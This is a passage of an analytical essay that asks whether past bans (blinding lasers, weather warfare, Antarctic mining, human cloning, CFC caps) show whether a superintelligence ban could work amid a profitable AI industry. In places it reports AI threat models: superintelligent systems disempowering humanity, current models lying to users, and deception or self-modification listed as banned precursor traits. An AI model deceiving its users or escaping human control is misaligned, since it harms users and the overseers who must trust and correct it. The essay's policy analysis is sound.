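# Banning superintelligence inside a profitable AI industry: which historical precedents apply

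## What would a superintelligence ban prohibit, and why are its precedents disputed?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies openly intend to. Since 2025, some scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban it by national law, treaty or both.

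The usual argument for a ban is that people may be unable to control a superintelligent system. Engineers train a modern AI system by having a computer adjust billions of internal numbers until the system does well on very large amounts of data, rather than by writing rules for its behavior. Nobody can yet read from those numbers what the system will do in unfamiliar circumstances. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such a system, if much more capable than people, could permanently disempower humanity and would plausibly cause its extinction. Their paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of this danger for longer than most. Experts disagree about the odds, and the paper reports that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%.

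Advocates of a ban point out that governments have forbidden technologies before anyone relied on them. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before armies had brought them into general use. A prohibition adopted before the forbidden thing is in use or on sale is called a preemptive ban. Critics answer that blinding lasers had no commercial base, meaning firms, investors, workers and customers that already earn from a technology or depend on it, while AI has a very large one. The strength of this criticism depends on what a ban would forbid, and proposals differ a good deal on that.

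### What the proposals would forbid

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are both met: a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This prohibition is a moratorium, a halt meant to last until a date or condition is met. It would forbid an end product, but the signatories did not have to agree on a test for that product or on any limit to the work that might lead to it, which probably made it easier for so many to sign.

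Andrea Miotti takes the signatures as evidence that a political coalition for a ban already exists, since they include both Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who once advised President Trump. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI plans to begin with domestic prohibitions and build an international agreement on them. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, wants the United States to act first and then join other countries in a "trust but verify" agreement, whose members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders. He thinks this could be enforced because advanced AI needs chips that come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and data centres large enough to show up in satellite images. He also thinks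 the opportunity will pass as better algorithms and smaller hardware make the work easier to hide. The systems he wants to ban would be fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. His ban would still target an end product, but he defines that product by its power over the state, whereas most definitions compare it with human ability.

The British bill would turn this idea into criminal law. ControlAI wrote it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives the same definition for the bill that reached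 Parliament.

A ban on that alone would affect no product now on sale, but the draft also covers research aims. The offence of developing superintelligence includes work designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill". The four initial skills are breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. A company would commit a separate offence by trying to have AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research themselves, unless a person had approved the aims and methods before each material stage. Individuals would face up to life imprisonment, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft sets no numerical cap on computation, but large suppliers would have to keep a register of who uses it and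 for what.

These clauses come close to the ordinary business of AI companies. Anthropic, a leading developer, withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of what Miotti calls its unprecedented cyberattack capabilities, so at least one of the four skills is already improving from one commercial model to the next. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits and that superintelligence is something different, but his bill would require developers to take precautions against improving certain abilities of the AI they build today. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government does not support the bill, even though more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

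US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would also impose a pause on systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

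A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic step of arithmetic. MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal estimates that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The pause would therefore stop work on the class of system that includes most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Casar stressed that it would not pause all AI.

The permanent ban's definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In early September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to that level. A prosecutor could argue that products now on sale fit this definition. Outperforming humans in most domains is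 a higher bar, but still well below greatly exceeding them at nearly everything.

Another clause is harder to interpret. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify one's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a ban on such characteristics could cover existing models, which Scher and colleagues note already lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. The question may have no practical effect for now, since Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill long odds in a Republican Congress. President Trump had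 also told the United Nations the day before that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", a broader use of the term than a ban on superintelligence needs.

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, relies most heavily on numerical limits. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join. Article I, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, forbids states from developing or seeking superintelligence. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. Other articles implement these bans through limits on training and hardware.

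| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Requires approval; inspectors monitor the run |
| Post-training (further training of an already trained model) above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

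Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. The agreement limits computation because it is easier to measure than capability, though how well one stands in for the other is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The limit is low enough that no company could lawfully train either model again, but people could keep using both because the agreement does not apply to existing models.

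A cap on computation alone would not stop AI capability from growing, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. MIRI would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and any method that would greatly raise general capability or greatly cut the computation it needs. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed. An international technical body would revise the thresholds as the field changed. If a state or group persisted in building superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to targeted cyber or military action. The arrangement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

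### The precedents and the objection

MIRI supports its draft with a long list of older agreements. Most concern nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American and Soviet arms reduction treaties, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. For Article I, MIRI cites the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has restricted several categories of arms since 1983. The convention's protocol banning blinding lasers resembles a superintelligence ban more closely than its rules on mines and incendiary weapons do, because those rules cover weapons that armies already had.

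Other advocates prefer the nuclear comparison. Miotti observes that sceptics once dismissed non-proliferation too, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan managed to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev and that leaders could do the same now. Neither example is a preemptive ban, because the bomb existed before the treaties did.

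Aimed at the preemptive bans, the commercial objection runs like this:

1. The bans that advocates cite covered technologies with no commercial base.
2. That absence explains why governments could adopt those bans and keep them.
3. AI has a large commercial base.
4. So the cited bans are poor guides to the prospects of a ban on superintelligence.

As a claim about the historical record, Premise 1 does not fit every case on MIRI's list. Shipyards and steelmakers earned a great deal from battleships in 1922, so the premise has to be about blinding lasers and similar cases.

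The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a causal claim. A ban on a weapon may last because armies see little use for it, because the public finds it repellent, or because other weapons do the same job. If any of these would have been enough alone, the lack of investors explains little about why the ban lasted. Testing the premise requires comparing bans on things that nobody sold with cases in which governments restricted a profitable trade, or tried to and failed.

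Even if all three premises hold, the argument removes only one reason to expect a ban to work and does not show that a ban would fail.

### What is on sale and what is not

Advocates reply to premise 3 that nobody sells superintelligence. Companies sell chatbots, coding assistants and access to models, and a law against superintelligence could leave all of these on the market. On this view, superintelligence is like the blinding laser, which a government can forbid before anyone's income depends on it.

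The reply works only if a law can separate superintelligence from the products on sale. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, thinks it can't. Replying to Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argued that there is no "black line test" to distinguish superintelligent systems from current ones, and no way to tell research that pursues superintelligence from other advanced research. The only effective option, he argued, would be to stop all advanced research and pull frontier systems from the market. Kaplan considers intelligence a judgement, more like beauty than a quantity, covering many competences that may have no common scale. He also thinks that self-improving software reaches a limit, that computers have only the goals people give them, and that satellite images of data centres would prove little because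 the same buildings can stream films or process shopping orders.

Kaplan would regulate what people do with AI, and his precedent is the car. More than a million people die in road accidents every year, and societies respond with seat belts and drink-driving laws because they value driving. Cars have about as large a commercial base as any technology in history. Miotti's precedent, by contrast, is a weapon that states restrain by treaty.

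Kaplan is right that an inspector could not use the wording of the 2025 Statement or of Miotti's essay to determine whether a particular model was over the line. MIRI more or less concedes this, since its Article I widens the ban because the location of the line is unknown. But a government can set a limit well short of where superintelligence might begin, without banning everything. A cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is crude, yet an inspector can apply it without settling what intelligence is, and it need not remove any model that has already been trained. MIRI's answer on data centres is that inspectors with access to the chips would check whether the chips are training new models or running old ones.

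The rest of Kaplan's complaint is still a problem for advocates of a ban. The less anyone knows about where superintelligence begins, the lower the limit has to be set, and the more of the industry's current work it covers. A cautious law would restrict training runs and research programmes that are already under way and funded by investors, even if superintelligence itself has not been built.

### Three measures under one name

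Part of the disagreement comes from calling three different measures a ban.

None of the proposals sets out to withdraw the frontier models that people now pay for. Kaplan thinks an effective ban would have to withdraw them, and a loosely drafted one might do so by accident, for instance through the "match or exceed" wording of early September or a literal ban on systems able to deceive. The commercial objection applies in full to withdrawing existing products, and the relevant precedents are cases in which governments closed trades that already had customers.

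Freezing AI capability at today's level would leave current products on sale but forbid better ones. The American pause would do roughly this for a time, and the MIRI draft perhaps for decades. The British bill would do it for particular skills. Companies would keep their current revenue but lose the growth their investors expected, so the objection applies more to expected profits than to present sales. The closer precedents are industries that governments allowed to continue under a limit on quantity or on some technical property of the product. The ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent for such a freeze.

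A ban on only a distant level of AI sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that AI systems may not pass, far above anything on the market. The Statement, Miotti's essay and the permanent part of the American bill all take this approach. The reply that nobody sells superintelligence is most persuasive for this kind of ban, and so is the comparison with preemptive bans. But AI companies are working toward that level, and as their models approach it, a prohibition that barely affected their business when legislators passed it starts to block their next product. A government that wants to act while the ban has little effect on business needs to have it in force, with a test that inspectors can apply, before the industry reaches the threshold.

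## Did bans on unbuilt technologies work because nobody was earning money from them?

People on both sides of the argument usually understate how close blinding lasers were to the market in 1995. By then the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing and had at least five laser weapons in prototype, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). It had sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, though troops never used them. In spring 1995 the China North Industries Corporation (Norinco) showed a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application, and the specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres for doing so. On 31 August the US Army ordered the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out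 a retina from 3,000 feet.

Companies had developed blinding lasers and were offering them for sale before the ban, but they had not sold many. Human Rights Watch believed that no country had started full-scale production or issued the weapons to its forces in significant numbers. The LCMS contract, worth $16.8 million, covered fifty working units and twenty-five low-power trainers. The Army planned another review in early 1997 before committing to the whole programme of about 2,500 units and $275 million. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reports a smaller first order, $12 million for 20 units, but describes the weapon as already in full-scale production. On either account, the American commercial base was a single order, and the supplier's parent company, Lockheed Martin, had annual sales of more than $20 billion. Premise 1 of the commercial objection,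 that the early bans covered technologies with no commercial base, is therefore slightly wrong about lasers, but the laser business was still too small for the comparison with AI to hold.

### How the laser ban came about

The order of events is a bigger problem for the objection, because for roughly twenty years nobody was openly selling a blinding laser and governments still would not ban one. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, by Arkin's account, and tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the 1986 text, and most of the others thought blinding lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which held four expert meetings on these weapons between 1989 and 1991 and then lobbied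 for a treaty.

That changed within months. In January 1995, 25 countries supported a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Norinco's leaflet then appeared, along with news that LCMS production was close. Doswald-Beck thinks these helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the weapon as a distant possibility and could see how fast it might spread. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September, the day after the Army placed its order, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch suspected that his staff had worded the policy so that the LCMS could go ahead. On 12 October the Pentagon announced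 that it had cancelled the LCMS anyway, and the next day the conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

A commercial base was therefore forming when the ban passed, and its first signs seem to have made the ban easier to get. The supplier lost a programme worth a quarter of a billion dollars within six weeks of winning the first contract. This is some evidence of how weak a supplier is when its only customer changes its mind, but much less evidence of how an industry with a billion customers would fare.

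The states also kept the ban narrow. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It also forbids giving or selling such weapons to anyone. Research, production and possession remain lawful. Ten states wanted to forbid production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

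Much of the bargaining was about protecting other lasers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and Britain warned that an early draft would force it to restrict their normal use. The final text exempts blindness caused incidentally by such systems, including those used against optical equipment. So military lasers as a whole did have a commercial base, and governments wrote the ban to avoid disrupting it. Advocates of a superintelligence ban could fairly cite this as a case where states banned one product of a valuable technology and left the rest alone.

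### Whether the laser ban has held

By March 2025 the protocol had 111 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's official list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. No army is known to have adopted permanent blinding as a way of fighting since 1995. Militaries had little earlier practice to give up. Doswald-Beck knew of only one deployment, a "dazzle sight" that British warships carried in the early 1980s.

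The pressure on the ban has come from weapons just outside it, such as dazzlers, which are lasers meant to overwhelm someone's sight briefly without lasting harm. As the protocol was about to take effect, Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) acknowledged that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes but warned that it appeared to be modifying others, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. Drollette (2014), an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that a beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage an eye at 50. British troops had used a dazzler with that range in Afghanistan, and one American model had a radar that shut off the beam if anyone came within 41 metres.

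Some reports of violations are weak. Futurism's *Chinese Military’s Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* relied on a 2015 article in which China's official military newspaper described the country's "blinding laser weapons", but the protocol does not forbid owning them. Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reported that the Philippines had accused a Chinese ship of blinding a coast guard crew that year. The coast guard said the blindness was temporary, so the ban would not cover the laser unless it was designed to blind permanently. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) established that a later story about a Chinese naval laser blinding a Filipino soldier was false.

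States gave up one use of laser weapons but kept another, shooting down drones, which has become a better market for the manufacturers. *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reports that American forces shot down drones with a laser in Texas.

### Weather as a weapon

The 1977 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD) was only partly preemptive, because the United States had already seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972, hoping that heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the technique as limited and unreliable and notes that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist.

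ENMOD forbids the hostile use of techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another member state. In an understanding recorded alongside the text, the negotiators defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. Nobody knows how to do most of what this covers, such as setting off earthquakes or diverting ocean currents. But civil cloud seeding was already a business in the 1970s, when small firms sold it to farmers and water companies, and it still is. The convention doesn't restrict peaceful uses, so those firms lost no business because of it.

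In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), legal scholar Matthijs Maas credits treaties with ending the Vietnam-era weather programmes, but American cloud seeding stopped five years before states signed ENMOD. The ENMOD ban has held, but no government has had a weapon that would tempt it to break the ban. Commercial interests did not affect whether the ban held.

### Mining in Antarctica

The bans on Antarctic mining and human cloning are closer precedents for a ban on superintelligence than either weapons ban is. In both cases, nobody was doing what the ban prohibited, but an established industry had the skills, the equipment and possibly the motive to try.

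The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 does not mention minerals. Interest in them grew in the 1970s, when oil prices rose and a research ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea. In 1977 the treaty's governing states asked their nationals to hold off on mineral activity while the states worked on rules. They began negotiating a mining agreement in 1982 and finished it in Wellington in June 1988 as the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. The convention would have allowed mining in stages. Companies could have prospected under their own government's supervision. Before anyone could move from prospecting to exploration, a commission of member states would have had to agree by consensus to open the area, and a smaller committee would then have had to approve the operator's plans.

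The convention could not take effect without the states that claim territory in Antarctica. In May 1989 one of them, Australia, announced that it would not sign, and France soon did the same. Environmental groups had been campaigning to make the continent a world park, and two accidents that year helped their campaign. In January an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground and leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. After the two refusals the mining convention could not take effect, and the other states had to choose between a ban and no rules on mining. In October 1991 they signed the Madrid Protocol, whose Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

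Several governments gave up the Antarctic mining convention reluctantly. The United States held out in the summer of 1991 until the others accepted a way to withdraw from the ban. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any of the governing states can call a conference to review it. The ban continues after that date, although people often think it expires then, and members cannot lift it until binding rules on mining are in force. But if an amendment adopted at such a conference has not taken effect within three years, a state may withdraw.

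This case partly supports the commercial objection. No company had a mine, a licence or a workforce in Antarctica, and nobody had found a deposit there worth the cost of extracting it. But governments had thought the possible profits important enough to hold six years of talks about them. They gave up income they expected, which is roughly what investors would have to do under a superintelligence ban, although the governments' expectations were vague and no one had borrowed money against them.

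The procedure also helped stop mining in Antarctica. A small group of states controlled the decision, and the mining regime needed the agreement of all the claimants, so two refusals were enough to block it. Because states had already agreed to hold off on mining until they had rules, blocking the rules kept mining on hold. A consensus requirement usually protects a state that wants to go ahead, as it might have protected the United States on lasers. AI companies don't have to wait for agreed rules, so they remain free to continue when a state refuses to agree.

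The ban on Antarctic mining has held for three decades without a hard test. Oil and metal prices have not yet been high enough to make mining there attractive. The protocol permits scientific research, and some British politicians suspect that Russia's seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea are prospecting presented as science.

### Cloning people

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned using the procedure to make babies. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Licensed scientists could still clone embryos for research. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States has never passed a federal ban.

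Fertility clinics had most of the skills and customers that a cloning business would need. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said in 2001 that they intended to clone babies for infertile couples. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because very few people want the procedure. The American record supports him, because no clone has appeared in the states without a ban either, so the laws cannot be the whole explanation. Most infertile couples can turn to IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and a clinic offering a method that failed hundreds of times for each birth would have risked lawsuits.

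The ban on human cloning has held even though companies openly sell cloned pets, horses and cattle. Human gene editing, which is cheaper than cloning and has more obvious appeal, gives advocates of bans less support. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, lists the genetic modification of humans among the things that societies have mostly resisted. But in 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, edited embryos that became children, and he went to prison for it.

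Cloning and Antarctic mining also differ from superintelligence in how they relate to the industry's existing work. The British law forbids a single act in a clinic, and the Madrid Protocol applies to one place. A copper company in Chile can improve its business without moving toward mining in Antarctica, and a clinic can improve its IVF results without moving toward cloning. AI companies, however, expect to reach superintelligence by improving the products they already sell. The middle category therefore shows that governments can forbid an established industry to take up a new activity when that activity is separate from its existing work. Miotti and Kaplan disagree about whether superintelligence is separate in that way.

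### Other reasons the bans may have lasted

The four cases have a good deal in common besides the shortage of income.

| Case | Income at stake | Demand for the forbidden thing | Substitutes | How a violation would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | One American order, one Chinese product on offer | Low, though some services disagreed | Guns, missiles | Distinctive eye injuries; stockpiles are easy to hide |
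| Hostile weather modification | None | Low, because it barely worked | Bombing | Hard to tell from natural weather |
| Antarctic mining | None on the continent | Speculative | Deposits elsewhere | Ships, camps and heavy equipment |
| Human cloning | None | Very low | IVF, donors | A DNA test of the child |

The evidence of low demand is strongest for blinding lasers, but even there it is mixed. Human Rights Watch interviewed people deep inside the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. Long-range guided weapons could already do most of what the lasers were meant to do, and someone firing a laser could not see whether the beam had hit or how far it had missed. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. But Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, and Lodal was defending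 a decision that his department had just made. At least one service, the Marine Corps, had wanted a weapon of this type before the policy changed. It ranked the weapon fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat, and hoped to have it fully operational during the 2002 financial year.

Moral revulsion clearly helped. The ICRC put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its campaign brochure, and Lodal admitted that blinding made many people uncomfortable. But revulsion alone had achieved little in the 1980s, when officials answered that it was better to be blind than dead. In 1995, governments also seem to have acted out of self-interest. In a briefing on the LCMS cancellation, the Pentagon cited an opportunity to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon, whose targets would have included American troops. A government that expects a technology to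 be used against it has a reason to ban it, whether or not its own companies profit from it.

The visibility of violations explains some of these bans better than others. An Antarctic mine would be almost impossible to hide. Blinding lasers are harder to detect, because the beam can be invisible and the protocol banning them has no inspectors, but doctors can recognise the injuries. They found burns consistent with a laser in the eyes of two American soldiers hurt during the Gulf War. Widespread use would therefore soon be discovered, although a stockpile might stay secret for years. ENMOD has lasted even though a modest violation could pass for bad weather, so a ban can last even when some violations are hard to detect.

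### The trouble with lists of successes

All four bans are well known because they held, which makes it hard to learn from them why they held. A much longer list of successful bans would have the same problem. If every successful ban in history covered something with no commercial base, but most failed bans did too, the lack of money would explain nothing. A test of premise 2 therefore has to include failed bans.

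Military demand was enough to defeat some bans even though nobody was earning money from the weapons. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, states meeting at The Hague agreed for five years not to drop explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". Aerial bombing had no commercial market, but several of the largest powers declined to renew the promise in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot threw bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. Biological weapons had no civilian customers either, and AI Impacts points out that the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing them and then kept developing them.

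Restrictions on the commercial side have had mixed results. Sandberg's examples of weak ones include American export controls on encryption in the 1990s and the long campaigns against file sharing and recreational drugs. People were eager to use all three. Among the restrictions that worked better, he lists those on digital audio tape recorders, which the music industry kept from becoming an ordinary consumer product, and on American online gambling, which a 2006 law stunted by stopping banks from processing the payments. The tape case shows that commercial interests can also support a restriction, since one industry's interests defeated another's.

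AI Impacts' largest example is American nuclear power. In 1973 the government's Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames regulators who kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical. It says the country built no new plants from 1978 until 2023, though it acknowledges in a footnote that this is not quite fair, because the dates mix the start of one project with the completion of another. Cheap coal and gas also contributed, as did demand for electricity that grew more slowly than planners had expected. Still, reactor builders were a substantial industry with customers and political allies, and their business stalled for decades while the plants they had already built kept running.

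A case like that counts against the strong version of premise 2, that a ban can work only if nobody is earning money from the technology. It is weaker evidence that an international ban would hold, because no treaty stopped nuclear power and other countries kept building reactors, although AI Impacts argues that even they mostly use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts also argues that innovation in general tends to cluster in a few places and often does not move when regulation crushes a cluster. If so, a few governments can slow a field for everyone. AI Impacts wrote with American leadership in mind, and the argument is weaker where a second country already has capable companies.

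### What the surveys of restraint miss

Maas has compiled a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His Verfassungsblog essay mentions atomic aircraft, "death dust" radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb. He counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. He rightly calls the entries candidate cases, since their causes vary so much. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it. Worries about cost as well as danger held back nuclear-powered aircraft. Neither case closely resembles a government giving up something it wanted and knew how to make.

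We can't calculate a success rate from such a list, because nobody knows how many technologies to count in the total. Maas thinks people err mostly toward pessimism, because they remember the weapons that appeared despite arms control, while machines that no one built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. He adds that when a state gives up a technology, observers tend to misread its motives. They assume that the technology would never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it had.

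That warning applies to the claim that these bans held because demand was low. Blinding lasers are easy to call useless now, thirty years after the armies that might have improved them stopped trying. Advocates who compile precedents have a different bias, because they stop looking when they find a ban that held. The first error understates what bans achieved and the second overstates it, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

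Maas argues against pessimism but partly concedes the commercial objection. Among the features that seem to have helped past restraint, he lists long development with uncertain payoff and "no intermediate profitable use cases", and he thinks AI lacks these or has them only weakly. This is a better version of premise 2, in which what matters is whether anyone can make money while developing the forbidden technology, even if the technology itself has no buyers yet. Teller's bomb offered no intermediate product to sell, whereas each improvement to an AI model can go on sale within months and help pay for the next.

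The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg cites, is a broader reason to doubt that bans last. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. If so, even bans that have held so far will eventually fail if that effort continues. The conjecture is hard to test because its supporters can always say that a successful ban will fail later. Sandberg takes it seriously enough to recommend speeding up protective technologies instead of relying on prohibition, and he notes that every ban he reviewed had gaps.

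The conjecture matters less for a moratorium than for a permanent ban, because it does not specify when a ban would fail. AI Impacts finds that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, and MIRI, whose draft lists the laser protocol's parent convention among its precedents, asks for a halt that could last decades. A delay that long could be enough if researchers used it to learn how to control a superintelligent system.

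### How far the causes can be separated

Each of the four bans combined little or no income with weak demand and a tolerable substitute, so any of the three could explain why it worked. Four cases would be too few to separate their effects even if the cases varied more. The failed bans help somewhat. Aerial bombing and Soviet biological weapons show that a lack of commercial interests is not enough for a ban to work when a government badly wants the technology. Nuclear power suggests that a government can hold an industry back despite commercial interests. Demand looks like the more basic cause, and a commercial base is often just the most visible sign of it.

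Sandberg reaches a similar view through different reasoning. He argues that bans tend to work where few people want the technology, where it needs large and visible facilities, or where one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail where the technology is cheap to develop unseen, where incentives are strong, or where many parties are involved. Profit is only one of those incentives. Frontier AI is easier to ban for as long as training needs huge data centres, but most of the other conditions make a ban harder.

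A commercial base probably does make a technology harder to ban by itself, because companies can hire lobbyists, employ voters and promise tax revenue. We can't measure that effect from the preemptive bans, because the only company with a contract to lose, Lockheed Martin, was selling to the same department that cancelled the weapon and had many other products to sell.

Nobody sells superintelligence, but investors are paying for progress toward it, and governments expect it to bring military and economic power. Nobody was selling the technologies in the four precedents either, but there was also little interest in them. To show that a ban could survive as much demand as there is for superintelligence, an advocate will need a case in which a government held back something that people wanted and were already buying.

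## What happened when governments capped or stopped profitable production?

Chemical companies were already selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around the world when governments agreed to cut them. The companies had introduced these gases to replace refrigerants that could catch fire or poison people, and later sold them for spray cans, air conditioners, foam packaging and cleaning electronics. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year, with the American company DuPont in the lead. Customers arguably had more at stake than the makers, since millions of refrigerators and cars had equipment that ran on CFCs.

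The Montreal Protocol of 1987 put an output cap on CFCs, meaning a legal limit on how much of a product companies may make, catch or sell. Within five years governments had agreed to lower the cap to zero. Attempts to limit whaling and plastics have gone much worse. A common explanation is that CFC makers stayed in business by selling a substitute that served most of the same purposes. If that is right, the prospects for a cap on AI depend heavily on what AI companies could sell instead.

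### How the Montreal Protocol ended the CFC trade

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that this was pure speculation. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, writes that American shoppers took the warning seriously anyway and cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays, at little cost, because other propellants worked nearly as well.

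European governments refused to follow. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, was one of the world's largest CFC producers, and the industry warned that regulation could destroy tens of thousands of jobs. World output fell for a while and, according to a DuPont position statement, stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. The decline came mostly from spray cans, and no government had yet tackled refrigeration.

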